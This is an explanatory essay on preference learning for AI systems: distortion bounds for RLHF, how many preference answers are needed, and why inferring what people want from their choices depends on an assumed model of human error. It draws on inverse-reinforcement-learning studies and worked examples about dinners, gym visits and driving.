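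The most alarming result of Gölz and colleagues is that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β under the full training procedure, which also keeps the tuned chatbot close to the model it started from. Their example has three responses, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, which the starting model almost never produces, so the scores of a and b depend mainly on how each does against c. Response b does slightly better against c because a tiny minority loves it, though a has a far higher average utility. The tuned chatbot has to stay near the starting model, so it can hardly produce c and ends up producing b.

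Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the training comparisons and the starting model. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse a version that clips the rewards, and find that in a representative case its distortion grows like βB, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of how often a response appears in the comparisons to how often the starting model produces it, so a thousandfold mismatch makes B only about 6.9. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Their plain-language summary concludes that the method does not usually break down just because users disagree.

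The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues had left the case without mismatch open. Oko and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether the method is hopeless. But "decent" still allows a large loss, because at β = 5 the lower bound of 2.53 applies to every method that gets one comparison per person, however well its data match.

All these bounds compare a method with the best single policy for everyone, but a system that can recognise its users can do better than that policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe two equally common types of user who prefer different responses, each getting a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. Any fixed mixture of the two responses averages 0.5, while giving each type its favourite averages 1. Their algorithm meets the optimal bound of Gölz and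 colleagues for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning, so real losses can be fairly small. Designers have to list the groups beforehand, which means making another choice about who counts.

### What the choices cost in bits

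The Borda rule for the dinner survey took 392 bits. The Copeland rule also fits on one line:

`sorted(range(10),key=lambda o:-sum(2*sum(r.index(o)<r.index(p)for r in D)>len(D)for p in range(10)))`

This is 100 characters, or 700 bits. Once both rules are in a library, choosing between them takes one bit, and in the example that choice determines whether A or B wins.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule can stay compact even with extra conditions. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, so a list of weights, θ, describes the person. Another list, ψ, summarises the effects of everything the system decides. A person's welfare is θ · ψ, and the population's welfare is the product of ψ and an average of everyone's θ, weighted however the designers choose. Maximising this is a standard problem in linear optimisation. A limit on how much harm the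 system may do to any person or group adds only a few lines, though it can rule out the option with the highest welfare for the whole population.

Some of the choices in an aggregation rule can take many bits to specify. "Everybody counts equally" is short once a table lists the people, but a separate ten-bit weight for each of a thousand people takes up to 10,000 bits. The specification must also include the features in the linear model and the measure of similarity used to handle near-copies. If a neural network supplies these, their description may be far longer than the rule.

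Apart from these cases, the aggregation rule is about as short as it looks, but that is no reason to trust it. The Borda and Copeland rules differ in length by 308 bits, and Kolmogorov expected description lengths to vary by hundreds of bits between reasonable programming languages. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no firm reason to choose one rule over the other, even when they produce different winners from the same data.

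## How much must the preference data carry?

The dinner survey assumed that a thousand people would each give a complete ranking without mistakes. Most systems instead collect answers to small questions, such as which of two dishes or two chatbot responses is better, and people sometimes answer wrongly. A system may therefore need many more answers than there are bits in the preferences.

### What one answer is worth

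An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, and it carries less if the system could partly predict it. Errors reduce the amount further. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give the information in an answer that is wrong with probability p as

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose Amina picks the dish she prefers 75 per cent of the time. Then p = 0.25 and each answer carries at most about 0.19 bits. One ranking of ten dishes takes 21.8 bits, so she has to answer at least about 115 questions. The minimum depends heavily on how reliable she is:

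| How often people pick what they prefer | Bits per answer | Answers to rank 10 dishes | Answers to rank 100 dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 22 | 525 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 41 | 990 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 115 | 2,800 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 750 | 18,000 |

A real system would need more than this minimum because it also has to confirm the order of every pair of neighbouring items. Gu and Xu prove that, for very long lists at 75 per cent reliability, the requirement is about 24 per cent above the minimum.

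The calculation assumes that Amina's errors are independent, so asking her the same question again helps. If she would repeat the same wrong answer, the system learns nothing by asking about any of the 45 pairs of dishes more than once. The 45 answers together carry at most 8.5 bits, well short of the 21.8 needed to specify the full order. Gu and Xu cite a proof that no method can reliably recover the exact order of a long list when errors repeat in this way.

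Finding only Amina's favourite of the ten dishes takes fewer answers, because it needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. That is at least 18 answers if each has a 75 per cent chance of being right. Letting her choose from more than two dishes at a time could also reduce the number, since a choice from eight carries up to three bits. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) proves that when each question offers m options and answers are nearly always right, ranking n options takes a number of questions proportional to n log n / log m. Amina's errors are probably most common between dishes she likes about equally, where a mistake does little harm.

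### More options, people and circumstances

In the table, ranking ten times as many dishes requires about 24 times as many answers. If people's tastes are unrelated, the number of answers needed also grows in proportion to the number of people, so ranking ten dishes for a thousand people takes at least 115,000 answers at 75 per cent reliability. If the system already knows a common order, and each person's ranking either matches it or differs from it only by swapping two adjacent dishes, the minimum falls to about 17,600.

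The amount of data needed can grow much faster when preferences depend on circumstances. Suppose the dishes Amina wants depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the weather is hot and whether she is eating alone. These facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If each combination had its own unrelated ranking, she would have to answer at least 118,000 questions, which would take about 246 days at one a minute for eight hours a day. A chatbot has too many options even to list, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words.

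Actual datasets are tiny by comparison. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) train reward models on Skywork v0.2, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs. Each verdict on which response is better carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most 77,000 bits, or 9.6 kilobytes. If a quarter of them were wrong, the limit would fall to 1.8 kilobytes, about as much as 300 words of uncompressed text. The prompts and responses take up far more space, but once the system has them, only the verdicts add information about which response was preferred.

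In the standard format, an entry consists of a prompt, the winning response and the losing one. It omits how much better the winner was, who chose it and why. Some datasets record more. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use two of these: Jester, which contains individuals' ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, and Sushi, which contains people's rankings of types of sushi. But they convert both into pairwise comparisons before fitting a reward model, and for Jester this discards the distance between a person's ratings.

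### Filling in the cases nobody asked about

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a bare list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give little or no guidance about a new choice. Reward functions are useful because they are compact, which means they also score options that nobody compared.

Suppose Amina chooses a hot vegetable curry over a mild ham pizza, and the model must predict her choice between a mild vegetable pizza and a hot lamb curry. She will want the lamb curry if she chose the first curry because it was hot, but the pizza if she chose it because it had no meat. Her first choice fits both explanations, so the prediction depends on which feature the model gives more weight to by default.

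Such assumptions can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of 1,000 dishes takes about 8,530 bits. If the score is a weighted sum of twenty known features, and eight bits are precise enough for each weight, the ranking takes only 160 bits beyond the description of the features. At 75 per cent reliability, the minimum number of answers falls from about 45,000 to about 850. This saving depends on having the right features.

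In practice, much of this built-in content comes from a pretrained language model, which developers turn into a reward model by training it further on preference pairs. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the others on Meta's Llama, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On the positively worded half of the prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love".

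Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data in earlier work. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variations of "Love", a difference that the training data do not explain. The original language models lean the same way before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and persisted.

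The effect is medium-sized, and one-word answers to sweeping questions are probably rare in preference data. But built-in assumptions are likely to matter most in rare cases, because the answers constrain them least there.

Collecting more answers of the same kind cannot fill some gaps in preference data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of an engine that its owner can keep or replace, at low or high mileage. Keeping it scores 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it scores −0.5 at either. Comparisons between keeping and replacing at the same mileage determine the differences, 1.5 and 0.7, but adding a constant to both scores at one mileage would not change any answer. A standard method of recovering scores from these preferences gives keeping the engine 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which preserves both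 differences but wrongly ranks keeping it at high mileage above keeping it at low mileage. Similarly, if a system only asked Amina to compare dishes from the same restaurant, her answers would not determine which restaurant to book.

An Arbital article raises a similar worry about values in general. Labelled examples may not contain the distinctions needed to settle every byte of a 1,000-byte definition of value, and according to the article, leaving 50 bytes ambiguous would be very bad. Those 50 bytes are 400 bits, so about 10¹²⁰ definitions would fit the examples equally well.

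In principle, 400 well-chosen, error-free answers would identify the right definition. If the answers were only 75 per cent reliable, it would take at least 2,100. Both numbers are a small fraction of the Skywork dataset, so the difficulty is in choosing the questions. If every example includes a conscious person, adding more like them won't show that an outcome is good only if somebody is conscious. A system that kept track of several possible definitions could look for futures on which they disagree and ask about those, but this only helps with definitions it has considered. The harm from any remaining ambiguity depends on how fragile value is, which Arbital illustrates but does not measure. A model may also resolve the ambiguity correctly without asking if its built-in assumptions are close enough to people's.

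### When there is no finished list to read

All these calculations assume that each person already has a complete, consistent set of preferences and that the system only has to discover it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If the person did consider them equally good, a small improvement to either one should settle the choice, but it may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such incomplete preferences in real people.

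If someone has no ranking between two options, a question that forces a choice won't reveal this, because the answer looks the same as a slight preference. The specification therefore needs a third possible answer and a rule for acting when someone gives it. It may also need more bits. Identifying one ordering of ten dishes takes about 22 bits if every pair is ranked, but about 43 if some pairs can stay unranked, because there are then about 6.6 trillion consistent orderings. One way to allow unranked pairs is to give each option a range of scores instead of a single number, and to count one option as better than another only if its whole range is higher.

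Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that the result depends on context. A person who judges how well a response follows instructions is assessing one quality in one setting. That judgement doesn't show how much the quality should matter elsewhere, or whether the response is good for the user overall.

They propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. A specification that uses this model needs a procedure for applying each value, a set of weights for each context and a way to recognise the context. The procedures can be complicated. Judging whether an action is helpful, for instance, involves working out what the other person is trying to do. In return, a system that knows why Amina chose the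 vegetable curry can make a better prediction about the lamb.

Preferences can also be intransitive, meaning they run in a circle. If a person could answer in any pattern about the 45 pairs of dishes, recording the answers would take 45 bits, again about twice as many as a ranking. As with majority comparison, pooled data can contain circles even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of a population ranks three responses A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote.

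Dong and colleagues use a circle with these numbers to show how the problem depends on a reward model's representation, meaning the features it computes from a response before scoring it. If the only feature is one that A and C share, the model must give them the same score. It then predicts an even split between them, although C wins two thirds of the time. With a second feature, the model can tell all three responses apart, but no set of scores fits the results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins two thirds of the time must score ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than its opponent, so A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A.

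A reward model's excess prediction error is provably the sum of two parts. One comes from distinctions that the representation discards, and the other from inconsistencies that no single score can fit. As the representation becomes richer, the first part tends to shrink, while a lower bound on the second rises. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, including Jester and Sushi, the total excess error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

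This is weaker evidence against rich representations than it may seem. In the three-response example, the best fit with either representation gives A, B and C equal scores and has the same total error. A model with a more detailed representation can always copy the scores of a less detailed one, so without other restrictions its best fit cannot be worse. The proof does restrict how far apart the scores may be, and training may miss the best fit, so real models can still do worse. More importantly, extra detail cannot resolve a circle. The specification needs either some of the hidden context (who gave each answer), so that the system can recover the three consistent rankings, or a rule for choosing when every option loses to another.

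Preferences also change over time. If Clara changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can aim for what she would want if she were better informed, which requires a model of what she would learn. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's tastes also drift, and that people deliberately cultivate new tastes and adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. The specification then needs either a test of which changes are legitimate or weights for Clara's past, present and future selves, which amount to another aggregation rule within one person. Serving only her current preferences avoids the weights, but the system might then manipulate what she wants.

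Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a simpler case, in which a person's true preferences are fixed but the person is still discovering them. Their example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that they like thrillers most. An observer sees only the viewer's choices and tries to infer how much the viewer enjoys each genre.

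They first assume only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that the viewer's average enjoyment per film eventually catches up with what the best genre would have provided. An observer who always guesses that the latest choice is the favourite will do almost as well as the viewer. But no method is guaranteed to recover the scores of the other genres. Someone who watches a thriller every night might dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally, and once the observer can predict the choice, seeing it again adds no information.

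The observer can recover all the scores if the viewer's choices are noisily rational and the viewer's own estimates approach the truth. The viewer then still picks the less enjoyable genres occasionally, and how often they pick each one shows how much less they like it. If the viewer's choices settle at 60 per cent thrillers and 30 per cent comedies, thrillers score (ln 2)/β more than comedies, where β again measures how reliably the viewer picks the better option.

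The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for this case requires the value of β, a limit on how slowly the viewer learns, and a convention that fixes the total of all the scores, none of which can be learned from the choices alone. The researchers also acknowledge that a chooser who fit the noisily rational model perfectly would have to estimate every reward perfectly, which real people cannot do.

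## Why do choices need a model of human error, and what if it is wrong?

The observer in the film example could work out the viewer's tastes only by already knowing how the viewer's choices departed from them. Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* isolates this difficulty by setting the others aside. Suppose a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what Clara would do after any sequence of observations, including what she would order in a new restaurant. The easy goal inference problem is to use this table to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers the problem wide open, and very tough even when the human makes simple decisions in a toy world.

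The table doesn't mark any of Clara's orders as mistakes. To do more than copy her, a system needs a rationality model (Christiano's term is error model) to determine which entries to change. This is why Christiano calls the model "the main affair".

Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models in machine learning, can't identify the right error model here, because every error model that reproduces the table is equally accurate, and so is the table with no error model. When the models are imperfect, the wrong one can even be more accurate. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but small mistakes about how the person pursues it might get two days wrong,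 making it less accurate.

Christiano thinks cognitive scientists are more likely to conclude that the question is badly posed than to supply the missing standard. Evolution shaped the brain as a mess of interacting processes. If there is a principled answer to what the brain as a whole is optimising, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what Clara is trying to achieve when she chooses dinner.

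### Noisy rationality and two ways to read it

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in its standard form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it if they choose perfectly from then on, with later rewards discounted. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and at β = 0 they are equally likely to take any action.

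Economists arrived at the same formula independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with an older branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. In the economists' models, people always choose their best option, and their choices look random only because the observer sees less of the situation than they do.

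The two interpretations call for different actions. Suppose Clara orders curry nine times and pizza once. If the pizza was a slip, a system meant to improve on her choices should order curry every time. If she chose pizza because she had eaten curry for lunch, the system should find out what she had for lunch and order pizza on days when it was curry. The formula fits her orders equally well in both cases and gives the same scores. So a designer who has chosen the formula and the value of β must still decide whether the unexplained part of Clara's behaviour is error.

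### One gym record, opposite preferences

Boris could have gone to the gym on twenty evenings and went on two. Suppose the effort of a session costs him 1 unit and the session brings a benefit R. Under noisy rationality he goes with probability σ(β(R − 1)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Setting this to 10 per cent gives

R = 1 − (ln 9)/β ≈ 1 − 2.2/β

At β = 5 the benefit is 0.56, which is positive but less than the effort. At β = 2 it is −0.10, so exercise harms him slightly even if the effort is ignored. If a gym opened next door and halved the effort to 0.5, a system that assumed β = 5 would recommend exercise to him, but one that assumed β = 2 would not.

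Now suppose Boris gives too little weight to anything that is not immediate. This bias is known as hyperbolic discounting. Rohin Shah illustrates it with chocolates in an interview with the podcast host Filan. Someone may prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but take the one chocolate when day 30 comes. In a common formula for the bias, a benefit that arrives after D days counts for 1/(1 + kD) of its full size.

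If the benefit of a session arrives after three days and k is 0.5, Boris divides its value by 2.5 when he decides. The benefit must then be 2.5 × 0.56 = 1.40, well above the effort, to explain his two visits at β = 5.

| Assumed error model | Inferred benefit of a session | Worth an effort of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality, β = 2 | −0.10 | No |
| Noisy rationality, β = 5 | 0.56 | No |
| Noise with β = 5 and hyperbolic discounting | 1.40 | Yes |

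All three models predict that he will go on 10 per cent of evenings, so his record gives no reason to prefer one over the others. A system that used either of the first two would stop reminding him about the gym, while one that used the third would try to get him to go.

Different data could distinguish between the three models. If Boris were asked today about a session a week from now, the hyperbolic model predicts that he would discount the effort as well as the benefit and say yes about half the time. The other two still predict one time in ten. But if he signs up for next week and then stays at home, we can't tell from the data which of the two was the mistake. Treating the 1.40 as what he really wants means assuming that his plans reflect his preferences better than his choices on the night do.

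Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation of a similar case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Alice waits until the last possible day. In one model, she is rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength.

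After six days, the noise-only model assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she completes it on the last day, the estimate returns almost to its starting point, because the model can now explain the whole record only by heavy noise, which leaves it unclear whether she cares. The model with discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The noise-only model is therefore most misleading during the days when Alice could use some help.

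We can also misread a person's choices if we ignore what they know or remember. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew it was closed would imply that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if a model assumes perfect memory, someone who keeps forgetting passwords might appear to enjoy resetting them.

### How many numbers does one bias need?

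Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which irrelevant digits changed how much people were willing to pay. A simple model of the effect is a weighted average:

offer = (1 − w) × what the item is worth to the person + w × the digits

Suppose w is 0.2 and a bottle of wine is worth £20 to Amina. She offers £18 after seeing the number 10 and £34 after seeing the number 90. A system with no model of anchoring would infer that she liked the wine nearly twice as much the second time.

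The model adds only one number, w, and an experimenter who assigns the digits at random can estimate it from enough offers. But w probably depends on how well Amina knows wine, how recently she saw the digits and how absurd they are as a price. Suppose it takes five numbers of eight bits each to describe how anchoring works in one person. The bias then adds 40 bits to the rationality model if everyone shares the same five numbers, but 40,000 bits, nearly twice the size of the dinner survey, if each of a thousand people has their own. So the number of bits added depends heavily on how much people's errors have in common.

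Outside the laboratory, the model must also define what counts as an anchor. Amina sees hundreds of numbers in a day, including the other prices on the wine list. Those prices are good evidence of what a bottle is worth, so she is sensible to adjust her offer towards them. The same weighted average describes this adjustment, with the prices in place of the digits. A model that removed both effects would discard something she had reasonably learned. The formula doesn't distinguish between learning from a price and being misled by a number, so somebody has to add that distinction.

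### Can a slightly wrong model give a badly wrong answer?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a model's errors affect what we infer people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measure error in the human model by KL divergence, roughly the number of extra bits per action needed to record a person's behaviour in a code designed for the assumed model. They measure error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

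The discouraging theorem applies whenever actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be either high or low. If the person picks 0.9, noisy rationality implies that they want high numbers. But suppose someone who wants low numbers has a fixation that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, fewer than one choice in a thousand falls inside it, and the model's error is only about 0.02 bits per action. Yet if only people who want low numbers have this fixation, choosing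 0.9 is overwhelming evidence that the person wants low numbers, the opposite of what the model implies.

Nobody is likely to behave like this. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction places the fixation exactly where the observation happened to fall, and that the person would almost never produce that observation. The theorem still rules out a guarantee based only on the model being close to the truth.

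The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. As a reward parameter changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that has become less likely as the parameter rises then can't become more likely again as it rises further. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

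The average covers only the situations the person encounters. Halving the model's error halves the bound, so a more accurate model of human psychology gives a tighter guarantee about the inferred reward. If c is small, though, the bound is loose. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

For particular biases, the model's error can be bounded in terms of the size of the bias, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose someone has five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and misjudges the probabilities of what happens next by at most 0.01 in total. The bound on the model's error is then 1,000, which is far too high to be reassuring.

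Their experiments are more reassuring than the formulas. In three small grid worlds, a simulated traveller chose between a distant goal and a nearer stopping point, with traps along the way and a 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some travellers underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. In both cases, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

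In each experiment, the researchers fixed everything except one number in the reward, such as the position of the landing pad. The encouraging theorem also assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, but behaviour alone does not generally determine a single reward. The results therefore apply once other assumptions have reduced what is unknown about the goal to a few numbers. They also concern the distance between reward functions, not the harm from acting on the wrong one, and in some environments a small difference in reward can lead to a large loss.

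Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) asked when a wrong model of behaviour still gives a right answer. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Even with unlimited data, a noisy-rationality model identifies the best actions only if people take their best action more often than any other.

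This condition separates harmless errors from harmful ones in the earlier examples. If Amina picks her favourite dish 75 per cent of the time, a noisy-rationality model will identify it, whatever causes the other 25 per cent. If Boris would be better off exercising but stays at home on 90 per cent of evenings, the model will get his preference backwards. Clara's pizza orders will mislead the model in the same way if they come from habit.

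The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are compatible because an inferred reward can be wrong and still be close to the true one. Under the conditions above, a slightly wrong model of human error usually gives a slightly wrong reward, but a model that assumes noisy rationality is more than slightly wrong about a person with a strong habit.

Calculations of uncertainty don't protect against this, because they assume that the error model is right. Bajgar and colleagues infer a range of plausible rewards instead of a single best guess. They tested their method on 100 random grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each from simulated agents that followed the noisy rationality formula with β = 2. The 90 per cent ranges contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, as they should. For Boris, the same kind of calculation would produce a narrow range around the wrong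 value, and the range would get narrower with every evening he stayed at home.

Systematic errors can also be useful to an observer who understands them. Hong and colleagues cite Chan and others (2021), who found that a person with a known type of irrationality can reveal more about the reward than a perfect decision-maker. A perfect decision-maker takes the same action under many rewards, so the action doesn't distinguish between them.

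### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

In 2019, Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to avoid writing down human biases. They used one neural network as the planner, gave it the environment and the reward function as inputs, and trained it together with the rewards to reproduce simulated human behaviour in grid worlds. Without further assumptions, the network and rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but the learned rewards were close to arbitrary. Agents that maximised them earned about zero true reward on average, as they would have with random goals.

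To do better, the researchers had to assume that people use the same planner in similar environments, and also either that people are close to optimal or that the true rewards are known for half of the tasks. To build in the assumption that people are close to optimal, they first trained the network to plan perfectly and only then let it adjust to the observed behaviour. When the rewards were known for half of the tasks, the network learned the planner from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in the rest.

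Shah concedes that he could not formally define "the same planner". A planner could follow one rule in one environment and a different rule in the next and still technically be a single planner. In practice, the assumption relied on neural networks tending to learn simple functions. He also told Filan that he had come to see noisy rationality as a fairly reasonable default, because a useful model mainly has to give every action some probability and better actions more. He added that it still goes wrong on systematic mistakes. For such a mistake to be noise, a coin would have to come up tails every time the person was in that situation, so the model implies instead that the person wanted the result.

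Schwarzer and colleagues rely entirely on tasks with known rewards and leave out the planner. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains a neural network to map behaviour directly to reward, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. They prove that with enough data, and under technical assumptions about the network and its training, the inferred reward approaches the best estimate that the behaviour allows. The behaviour can be arbitrarily irrational, as long as it comes from the same distribution in training and in use.

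They tested this on simulated robot arms. In the full experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. Some simulated demonstrators only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. The system inferred rewards from these gestures, and an arm trained on those rewards moved the object 82 per cent of the way to its goal on average. An arm trained on the true reward moved it 90 per cent of the way, and arms that imitated the gestures made no progress.

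Consistent errors did little damage. If the demonstrator always aimed at a point offset from the goal in the same way, the network learned to correct for the offset. Random errors did more damage because they destroyed information. On the grid-world tests Shah and his co-authors designed, a version of this method matched or beat their method for all twelve types of simulated demonstrator.

Schwarzer and colleagues describe their approach as replacing the design of behaviour models with data, and it needs a lot of data. The full training set for one family of robot tasks contained 12.8 million labelled situations. With 80 tasks and 100 labels for each, the robot arm covered 50 per cent of the distance in the simpler task of reaching a point, and 2 per cent in the task of picking up and placing an object. A simulator provided the labels, which correspond to knowing what the person wants. The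 researchers list estimating rewards from weaker evidence, such as preferences or facial expressions, as an open problem.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) return to explicit error models and base theirs on a theory from cognitive science. In their model, a driver pays attention to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. The driver favours small sets of objects that lead to good plans. A few extra parameters describe biases, such as a tendency to overlook ice.

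They simulated 1,000 drivers in a grid world, each with different tendencies to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 trips per driver, they recovered the tendencies for ice and cones well. The tendency for parked cars was harder to recover, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias. In a second test, they simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from real traffic and recovered three biases for each driver from the equivalent of twelve minutes of driving.

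They also gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. The method could explain the trips only by adding a reward for driving on ice, increasing the noise and changing the discount factor. The fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the driver in the fitted model mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination. So changing the reward cannot always reproduce the effect of a planning error. A poor fit like this is helpful because the designer can tell from it that something is missing from the model, which was not possible with Boris's record.

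The drivers in these tests were all simulated. Banerjee and colleagues assumed the reward was known and inferred the planner, whereas inverse reinforcement learning normally does the reverse.

### Better predictions of real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers both a reward and part of the planner from real people's behavior. Standard methods assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners, each of which adds up the same reward over a different number of future steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later. A separate network sets the weight of each planner based on the current situation.

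The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly in situations it had not been trained on.

| | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| With varying foresight | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Fixed rule based on time to collision | 48.5 | 79.4 |
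| Plain imitation | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Varying foresight improved the predictions by 9.8 percentage points for crossing and 8.9 for overtaking. But plain imitation, which doesn't model goals, still predicted single actions best for crossing, and for overtaking it tied with a simple rule about when a collision would happen. This real dataset illustrates Christiano's objection to "more accurate is better", because a designer who picked the method that best predicted single actions would pick one that infers nothing about what people want.

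The new planner also changed the inferred rewards much less than it changed the predictions. Rewards from the standard and new methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Rewards from two training runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planner made little more difference than retraining. This fits the view that inferred rewards are not very sensitive to moderate errors in the human model. But the two methods share most of their design and may share mistakes, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

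It is also uncertain whether the inferred foresight is a real property of the participants. In the crossing task, people whose inferred foresight varied more tended to report less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30). When Kim and colleagues controlled for each person's score, the correlation weakened to −0.23, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The link between impulsivity and changes in foresight near a vehicle was negative in one task and positive in the other. Kim and colleagues suggest that impulsive people exaggerate whatever adjustment is usual in the task.

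### How far do small error models reach?

Simple error models work well in some practical applications. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned people's preferences between routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, and to Rawat and Rust's knowledge it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real problem. Kim and colleagues report that this work used a fixed planning horizon of ten steps, which predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. Almost all the complexity was therefore in the description of what people want from a route, and very little was in the model of their errors.

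Route choice suits this approach because drivers repeat the same kind of decision many times and soon find out when a route was slow. Their most frequent choice is therefore usually reasonable, which is close to the condition Skalse and Abate found for noisy rationality. Christiano agrees that simple error models can work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they can work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where the consequences spread well beyond any simple domain. He thinks a model of human imperfections is probably no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

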